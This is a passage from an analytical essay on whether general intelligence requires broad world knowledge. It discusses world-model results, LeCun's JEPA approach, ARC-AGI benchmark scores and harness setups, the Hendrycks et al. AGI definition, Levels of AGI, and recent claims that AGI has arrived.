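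The main theorem also covers only the environment where the agent has to meet its goals, since *P* is defined for that environment's states and actions. An agent that could reach any intersection in Manhattan by any required sequence of stops would reveal a map of Manhattan, but nothing about Paris or human anatomy. The theorem would show that an agent has a model of the whole world only if the agent were close to the best possible at long tasks everywhere. Richens and colleagues add that although the agent's choices contain the model, this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

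### LeCun's bet on video and action

If a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, it may make sense to train one directly. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and now runs AMI, a startup with $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

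The case starts from knowledge that people seldom write down in detail. A toddler learns by watching and dropping cups that they fall when nothing supports them, long before reading about gravity. Video shows such events, but most of a video is unpredictable. Nobody can say exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, so a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter. LeCun attacked pixel prediction in a September 2026 lecture, covered in Chinese by 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

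LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a hidden part. Training compares the two lists and never compares pixels, so the lists can leave out whatever is unpredictable. To support planning, the predictor also needs to take account of actions:

*z*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *g*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

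Here *z*ₜ is the list for the current scene, *a*ₜ is an action, and *g* is the predictor. A robot can try out many action sequences inside the model, choose the one that should bring it closest to its goal, carry out the first action, then look again and repeat.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system trained first on a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), fewer than 62 hours of robot video were enough for it to plan movements for real robot arms without any training on the particular tasks. This suggests that watching can supply much of the background knowledge that acting requires, but moving objects with an arm is a narrow skill compared with what language models do. When the system had to predict the next action in kitchen videos, its five best guesses included the right one only about 40% of the time. Tech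 Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the aim of JEPA but found current models brittle.

Those who expect more from text reply that it already contains a huge number of descriptions of actions and their results, and that a network predicts such text better if it models what the text describes. *From Word to World* (2025) gives some support to this view. Language models further trained on the results of actions in text-based environments kept track of the situation over long sequences, and agents that used these models made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of it the training covered.

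This evidence partly supports LeCun too, because these models needed training on actions and their consequences as well as ordinary text. They are still weak at long plans. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, reports that models for operating computers identify the state that follows a single step fairly reliably but are much worse at planning a whole procedure. Small errors add up over many steps, as they do in Cyc's long chains of rules.

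The experiments so far suggest that training data should show the results of many different actions, including bad ones, and that this matters more than whether the data are text or video. Random taxi routes and random Othello games showed this range better than expert examples did. But none of these experiments compares text and video in a system as broad as a current language model, so LeCun could still be right about physical skills.

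### World models and premise 3

If training on text produces good world models, then acquiring broad knowledge also brings much of general intelligence. That would make premise 3, that general intelligence requires knowledge as broad as humanity's, somewhat more believable. The breadth argument would still fail, because single systems already acquire very broad knowledge from text.

If LeCun is right, a system could hold more facts than any person and still plan badly. Breadth would then be the wrong thing to measure, because more facts of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and a system with fewer facts but a better model of their consequences might be more intelligent. The evidence is mixed. Networks form world models, but these are often partial ones that fit the task they were trained on and fail just outside it.

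A good world model also reduces how much a system has to store. A street map replaces 21 million sets of directions, and Newton's law replaces tables of forces for every planet. This counts against premise 3, because a system can work out many particulars that it has never stored. It can't work out everything, since even the best planner has to learn the street map or be given it.

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives some support to the weak form of the breadth argument, that the need for knowledge slows or caps a machine's advantage. They infer from it that an agent can be general only where it can learn how its surroundings work. In complex and unpredictable settings, it will have to keep learning as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds.

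## ARC-AGI: a test designed to leave stored knowledge out

If an agent has to keep learning as it acts, how well it learns may matter more than how much it knows at the start. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence based on this idea. It also introduces a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI), which is meant to give no credit for stored knowledge.

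### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or with data. Suppose someone records a good response to each of a vast number of situations in a video game. A program that finds the closest recorded situation and copies the response could play very well, but it would be useless at any other game. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top Dota 2 players. Within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

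On this view, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of practice count against it. Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system learns new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it is given. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of *V* · *S* · *G* / (*P* + *E*).

- The tasks make up the system's scope, and *V* is how much we value success at each one. Chollet thinks a measure of human-like intelligence should use tasks that matter to people.
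- *S* is the skill the system reaches.
- *G* is the difficulty of generalizing. It is high if the simplest program that does perfectly in training would need a lot of rewriting to cope with the real task.
- *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before it starts practicing.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale as *P*.

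Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. The first starts with *P* = 0.1 and needs *E* = 0.3, while the second starts with *P* = 0.7 and needs *E* = 0.1. The first counts as twice as intelligent on this task because its *P* + *E* is 0.4 rather than 0.8, although it needed three times as much practice. Prior knowledge can also lower a system's score a second time, because Chollet's full definition of *G* takes into account what the system already contains, so a well-prepared system faces an easier task.

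The formula penalizes only knowledge that is relevant to the task. Knowing the films of minor actors barely lowers a language model's score for learning chess. The definition is therefore neutral about breadth of knowledge itself.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can find the shortest solution to every task. Chollet also thinks measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He therefore recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, using a test that states what knowledge it assumes.

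### Core knowledge and a puzzle

ARC assumes only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or very early in life and largely share with other primates. Chollet lists four kinds:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
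- Space has directions, distances, shapes, symmetries, and insides and outsides.

The test leaves out language, pictures of real things, and learned symbols such as arrows. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of colored grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to produce the second one exactly. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns, and ten colors. The original version had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret, and allowed three attempts at each answer.

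One of Chollet's puzzles has a red object that moves towards a blue one. A version with only one row might look like this, with dots for empty cells:

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red · · · blue | · · · red blue |
| Example 2 | red · blue · · | · red blue · · |
| Test | · blue · · red | ? |

A solver with no idea of an object could describe Example 1 as "the first cell loses its red and the fourth cell gains it", but that rule fails on Example 2, where the second cell turns red. A solver that sees a single red object moving might try "red moves three cells to the right", which also fails on Example 2. "Red moves right until it touches something" fits both examples, but in the test the red cell is already at the right-hand edge. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits both examples and gives "· blue red · ·" in the test.

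This example shows what *G* measures. The simpler rule about moving right worked perfectly in training but failed in the test. A person easily avoids this mistake by thinking of red as heading for blue, an idea that comes from core knowledge about objects and goals.

### Small networks that know almost nothing

The best evidence that such puzzles need little world knowledge comes from very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million weights. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, TRM solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original test, and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor. At 2 bits per weight, TRM could store 1.75 megabytes, about a seventieth of Landauer's estimate for a person.

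TRM makes up for its size by going over a puzzle repeatedly. It starts with the puzzle *x*, a first answer *y* and a list of working numbers *z*. One small network *f* performs two kinds of update:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), several times, and then *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).

In the first update, TRM processes the puzzle again using its current answer, and in the second it revises that answer. It repeats the whole cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that TRM's predecessor used two separate networks with 27 million weights and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

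TRM depends on training for these particular puzzles, so it isn't a small general reasoner. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde explains how this training works in a similar model that matched TRM's score. The network starts from random weights and trains on the practice puzzles and on the solved examples in the test puzzles, with only the final answers hidden. It also learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which determines which puzzle's rule it applies. A new puzzle therefore requires more training, whereas a person can attempt it right away. Training Vakde's model took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

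Other systems also do fairly well with little knowledge. CompressARC trains on no outside data and scores roughly 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by handwritten versions of core knowledge, and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Writing down core knowledge was evidently a much smaller job than writing down common sense for Cyc.

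### Whether the test removes the advantage of knowledge

Large models trained on much of the internet now score far higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%. If the test leaves knowledge out, it is odd that the systems with the most stored knowledge do best.

Knowledge clearly isn't enough to score well. NVIDIA's general-purpose model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9%, well below TRM, though the two may not have faced exactly the same puzzles. Besides storing more facts than small models, large models can write out long chains of reasoning, try several rules and check each against the examples, and a good part of their lead probably comes from this. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* dates the turning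 point to December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3-preview passed 75% on ARC-AGI-1.

But some of the lead probably comes from knowledge that the test was supposed to exclude. Chollet wanted a game that nobody could practice for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles, and concludes that the reasoning of current systems is still tied to what they know. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported signs that large models had been trained on ARC data, and The Decoder says that laboratories now tune their systems to the test. A model trained on millions of programs has also learned standard ways to copy, rotate and fill shapes, which helps on ARC even if nobody chose the programs for that purpose.

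The test therefore removes the advantage of knowing contract law or the capital of France, but not that of knowing about puzzles. Chollet's rule in 2019 was that developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, which, applied strictly, would exclude every large language model. An ARC score measures *S*, the skill reached, and indicates intelligence in Chollet's sense only if *P* and *E* are small or known. The survey found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

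*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a system that produces the right grid has learned a rule it could reuse on closely related problems. A score for correct grids can't show whether it has.

The contest results show that a system can do very well without looking anything up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026. The best of them scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier, and all the winning systems can run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system built on a language model with 176 billion weights. To fit the model on the permitted hardware, Frieder removed some of its experts and compressed the rest to three bits per weight. The model presumably lost some of its facts, but the system still scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

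No system as small as TRM has come close to these scores. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard. So a moderate score does not require broad world knowledge, but nobody has yet shown whether a very high score does.

### Games without instructions

Chollet had listed ARC's weaknesses from the start. He thought a better test would let the solver ask for new examples, try answers and get feedback, and would score it on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does something close to this.

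In ARC-AGI-3, an AI player faces an unfamiliar game without being told what the objects, rules or goal are. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a set of legal actions. It has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

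The score compares how many actions the player uses on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A player gets 100% by completing every level with no more actions than the baseline. Many people fall short of that standard because they don't finish every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

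Counting actions is a rough way to measure *E*, because each action gives the player some experience of the game. It doesn't measure *P*, what the player knew about games beforehand.

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, although it had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In September, GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on games that are not public, in two setups and at six levels of reasoning effort:

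| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning state kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the second setup, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra was much more expensive than people, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while human testers earned roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Chollet's formula ignores such costs, though he suggested other versions could include them.

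### Memory within a task

The two setups differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it.

OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

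The weights were the same in both setups, so knowledge stored during training can't explain the gap. Astra lost about 36 points at maximum effort because it failed to keep what it had learned minutes earlier. Keeping its reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the score also rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when there was presumably little reasoning to keep. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of that rise.

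ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because this setup treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That demand is reasonable, since someone who understands a game well should be able to write down what matters. But the second setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because no human tester had to forget their thoughts between moves.

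Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Faisal reports that in the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With their reasoning kept, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%.

Good external notes can do much of the same work. Frieder's agents test a guess about a game with a few actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code in files that outlast the context window. They scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games where it had scored 13.3% in the standard setup. (They reran games that went badly at a higher effort setting and kept the better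 score, which helped somewhat.)

Such a program is literally a world model, and the AI built it during the game. Astra did something similar when it had a place to run code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, then modeled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what it observed. This work required few facts about the world beforehand, but it did require a place to store new ones.

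### Breadth as a product of intelligence

ARC Prize does not regard these scores as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof, and it repeated this after Astra's results. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They also have definite goals, unlike much of life. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

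Chollet was similarly cautious in 2019. He speculated that a system able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but said this might prove completely wrong, just as earlier hopes for chess programs had. He also admitted that nobody had shown ARC scores to predict performance at anything else. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but weaker evidence about how efficiently it would learn to run a shop.

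Even so, if Chollet is right, there is little reason to accept premise 3, that general intelligence requires knowledge as broad as humanity's. A bright teenager knows hardly any law, medicine or plumbing but could learn any of them. On this account, the teenager is already generally intelligent, and such a mind acquires broad knowledge if it has enough time and opportunity. A system does need core knowledge to begin with, but that is a short list that people largely share with monkeys.

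A defender of premise 3 can reject the definition. Chollet says it isn't the only valid one, and an employer who needs a tax lawyer today will care more about competence than about the ability to acquire it. Broad knowledge also makes learning easier, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued, because a new task often resembles an old one. Chollet's formula counts this help as prior knowledge and gives no credit for it.

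Efficient learning also affects the weak form of the breadth argument. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends a quarter of its time waiting for trials can't speed up more than fourfold. Astra needed about half as many actions in games. If a machine similarly needed half as many trials, the limit would rise to eightfold. It is unknown whether Astra's advantage would carry over from games to crops or patients.

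## The 2025 definition of AGI: a test that counts knowledge

Chollet's formula gives a system no credit for what it already knows, while the definition Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 gives it a little. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt tests that psychologists use on people and award up to ten points in each of ten areas, including general knowledge, for a total score out of 100%.

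The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which most major intelligence tests are now based on. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It groups many narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, into a smaller number of broad ones. People who are strong in one broad ability also tend to be strong in the others, so the theory places a single general factor above them.

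*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this work. Hendrycks and colleagues do use it, but they weight the areas equally because they don't know which matter most. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI has to show the same pattern.

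### What a well-educated adult has to know

The ten points for general knowledge are split equally among commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. For commonsense, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on a set about everyday morality. For science, social science and history, it needs the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. That grade often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take the exam.

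The top grade in two subjects is enough for full marks in each of these three parts. A system could therefore earn six of the ten points by earning the top grade in chemistry, biology, psychology, microeconomics, US history and art history, as long as it hadn't memorized the answers. It wouldn't need to know any law, medicine or engineering. A diligent 18-year-old could meet this standard, so the definition requires knowledge, but not the breadth that premise 3 of the breadth argument requires.

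Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI would need far more of humanity's knowledge, including much that nobody has written down.

Testers turn search off for commonsense questions and for tests of long-term memory and hallucination. They allow it for current affairs (worth one point), presumably because fixed weights can't contain this week's news.

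### High marks for knowledge, none for new memories

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the test to two OpenAI models, with these results:

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
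| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The two knowledge points GPT-4 lost were both for culture. Some culture questions involve recognizing a face or a tune, and GPT-4 scored zero for both vision and hearing, so it may have lost the points more because it could not see or hear than because it lacked knowledge.

The tests of long-term memory storage check whether a system can learn something and keep it. In one, the system is introduced to several invented people, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then has to recall each person's hobby in a new session. In another, it learns a cipher and has to use it two days later, given only its name. Neither model earned a point on these tests. In retrieval, both models could produce ideas and words quickly but lost all four points for accuracy because they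 hallucinated too often.

Developers can work around these weaknesses with long context windows and search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A context window can hold all the code for a project, but they argue that this becomes too expensive and unreliable when a task takes weeks. Search supplies published facts but can't replace a system's memory of its own experience.

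The definition's rules make sense for measuring what a model can do unaided, but they may understate what a whole system can do. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, would do badly on the memory tests without his notebook. Someone who employs an AI agent will care much more about whether it remembers last week's instructions than about where it keeps them.

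### How little perfect knowledge adds

If OpenAI had taught GPT-5 everything that anyone has ever written down, its knowledge score would have risen from 9 to 10 and its total from 57% to 58%. Mastering a third science would have added nothing, since two already earn full marks. General knowledge makes up only 10% of the total, so a system with none of it but every other ability would score 90%.

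The second of these systems could hardly exist, because knowledge also contributes to other areas. Identifying a husky in a photograph requires knowing what a husky is, and the mathematics tests require knowing calculus. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together accounted for 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. Hendrycks and colleagues say that models do well in these areas because they can draw on vast training data. The 10% weight for knowledge therefore understates how much a system has to know, although a system gets no credit for knowing more than a well-educated person.

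### Averages that hide gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each area as well as the total, because a high total can hide a serious weakness. They warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired by this "amnesia".

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead. If *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores in *n* areas, the generalized mean is

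*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives weak areas more influence. At *p* = 0 the result is the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root), and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10 in two areas, these three values of *p* give 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

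Based on the scores in the table, a perfect knowledge score would also barely increase GPT-5's geometric mean, from 15.3% to 15.5%. A memory storage score of 30% instead of zero would increase it to 54%.

Fourati is right that an average can make a lopsided system look better than it is, but the new numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number 1,000 times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean. Fourati also points out that 24% is much closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Leading models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but a model with no long-term memory would score a little under 40% on Fourati's measure even if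 it were perfect at everything else.

The method works less well for subjects than for faculties. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the five parts of general knowledge, GPT-4's score falls from 80% to 6% because of its zero for culture. A surgeon can be excellent while ignoring popular culture, but someone who can't form new memories will struggle at most jobs. Penalizing every gap in knowledge this heavily would make most people look unintelligent.

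Burnell and colleagues instead criticize existing tests, including this one, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Many of this test's pass marks are indeed round numbers, such as 80% or 85%, rather than scores that a sample of adults achieved.

### Levels of AGI: breadth kept apart from performance

Adding up points also makes it harder to tell whether a system does many things adequately or a few things superbly. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, uses separate scales for performance and generality. It places AlphaGo at the "Virtuoso" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only as a narrow system. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the scheme puts the general systems of about 2024 no higher than "Emerging AGI", the lowest of its five levels for AI. The scheme deals separately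 with autonomy, or how people and the system divide the work.

A system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to count as general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general for systems that cover several fields. This category is useful because a model that can do law and programming but not much else is neither narrow nor general.

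*Levels of AGI* may require much more knowledge than the 2025 definition. The second of its five levels, "Competent", requires a system to perform most tasks as well as the median skilled adult. If that means comparing its tax returns with those of accountants and its wiring plans with those of electricians, a Competent AGI would have to know dozens of trades, which no person does. This reading supports premise 3 more than any of the other definitions do. But it still doesn't require all human knowledge, and language models already have much of what has been published.

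The amount of knowledge the scheme requires depends on which tasks the testers choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the scheme needs to specify more fully how percentiles relate to levels, and that the laboratory behind it would still be involved in choosing the tests and revising the levels.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether anyone is general

Yann LeCun thinks such scales measure something that doesn't exist. On a podcast in late 2025, he called general intelligence "complete BS", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He considers people extremely specialized and objects to calling the human level of intelligence "general". Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

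Hassabis argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable by comparing it to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, he thinks brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, but he accepts that any real system will specialize to some extent. LeCun is talking about what people can do efficiently with the brains they have. Both could be right, and much of the dispute is about which of these abilities should be called "general".

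Neither position depends on how much a system knows. LeCun's favorite paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, is that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything important that they do, and to fill in for them where they lack the skill. It would need to be able to acquire knowledge in any of those fields, but not to hold all of it at once.

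Hassabis also sees the remaining gaps as lying outside stored knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He said the ability to learn was among the things still missing. By October he expected AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

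He has also proposed a test that controls what the system knows. The technology writer 程 (2026) calls it the Einstein test in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Researchers would give an AI all scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and an explanation of the photoelectric effect.

This test lets a system have very broad knowledge and measures what it can add to it. It avoids the main problem with testing a modern model on relativity, that the answer is in its training data. But it is far too hard to be a test of human-level ability, since hardly any physicist of 1905 would have passed. A system could fail it and still match a well-educated adult in every area that Hendrycks and colleagues list.

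### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists, but deny that it fits on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. There are a great many of both, and no correct way to weight them. Humans are also an odd standard for AGI, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody defines AGI as matching an ape.

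Their argument counts against any single AGI score. They say that crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems) can't be weighed against each other without an arbitrary choice. Different weights would change GPT-5's total considerably. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven areas shared the remaining 40%, its total would rise from 57% to 74%. If long-term memory storage counted for half and the other nine areas shared the rest, the total would fall to 32%.

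The choice of weights matters less near 100%, because a system with full marks in all ten areas would score 100% under any weighting. The threshold for AGI is therefore less arbitrary than the percentages below it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that the choice of areas is arbitrary too, and that AI may never go through a stage of being like people overall. They expect it to remain "strange", far better than people at some things and worse at others. If so, a system could transform the economy without scoring 100%, for example because it still couldn't remember a stranger's hobby for two days.

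On this view, what an AI knows or doesn't know is weak evidence of how intelligent it is. An AI that has memorized an encyclopedia may be unable to plan a trip. One that makes a ridiculous mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, may still be highly intelligent, just as intelligent people are fooled by optical illusions. This is a sensible warning about single tests, though a pattern of failures across many tasks would still be informative.

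### The claims that AGI has arrived

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They assume that humans have general intelligence and look for similar evidence in machines. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes several of their examples. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. Other models had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

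Chen and colleagues treat success in many fields as evidence of generality, but they don't require a system to know everything. A critic who follows Chollet could object that passing exams in many subjects may show only that a model has read many textbooks, though reading textbooks explains confirmed new hypotheses less well. The commentary and the 2025 definition also use different criteria, so a model with no lasting memory can qualify as generally intelligent under the first but can't reach 100% under the second, however much it knows.

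*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the commentary treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. The difference matters because many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for *Scientific American*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, much as *Levels of AGI* does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

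Agüera y Arcas gives world knowledge a larger role in AGI than anyone else in this debate. He argues that AGI arrived with language models because predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that masters this task can take on an open-ended range of others. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, concludes nearly the opposite from the same training, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. Agüera y Arcas better explains how current models became so versatile, but their need for so much text doesn't show that every general system would need it.

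In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two executives made the claim more bluntly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Readers therefore can't tell what part, if any, breadth of knowledge plays in their claims.

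AGI Society, an organization for AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating work. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard questions from many academic fields. This result comes closest to measuring breadth of knowledge, but the use of tools makes it hard to tell knowledge stored in the model from information it retrieved.

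Some proposed tests require a wide range of achievements rather than facts. The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy specialist Miles Brundage had set. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. It also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, and that Astra only formalized and checked it.

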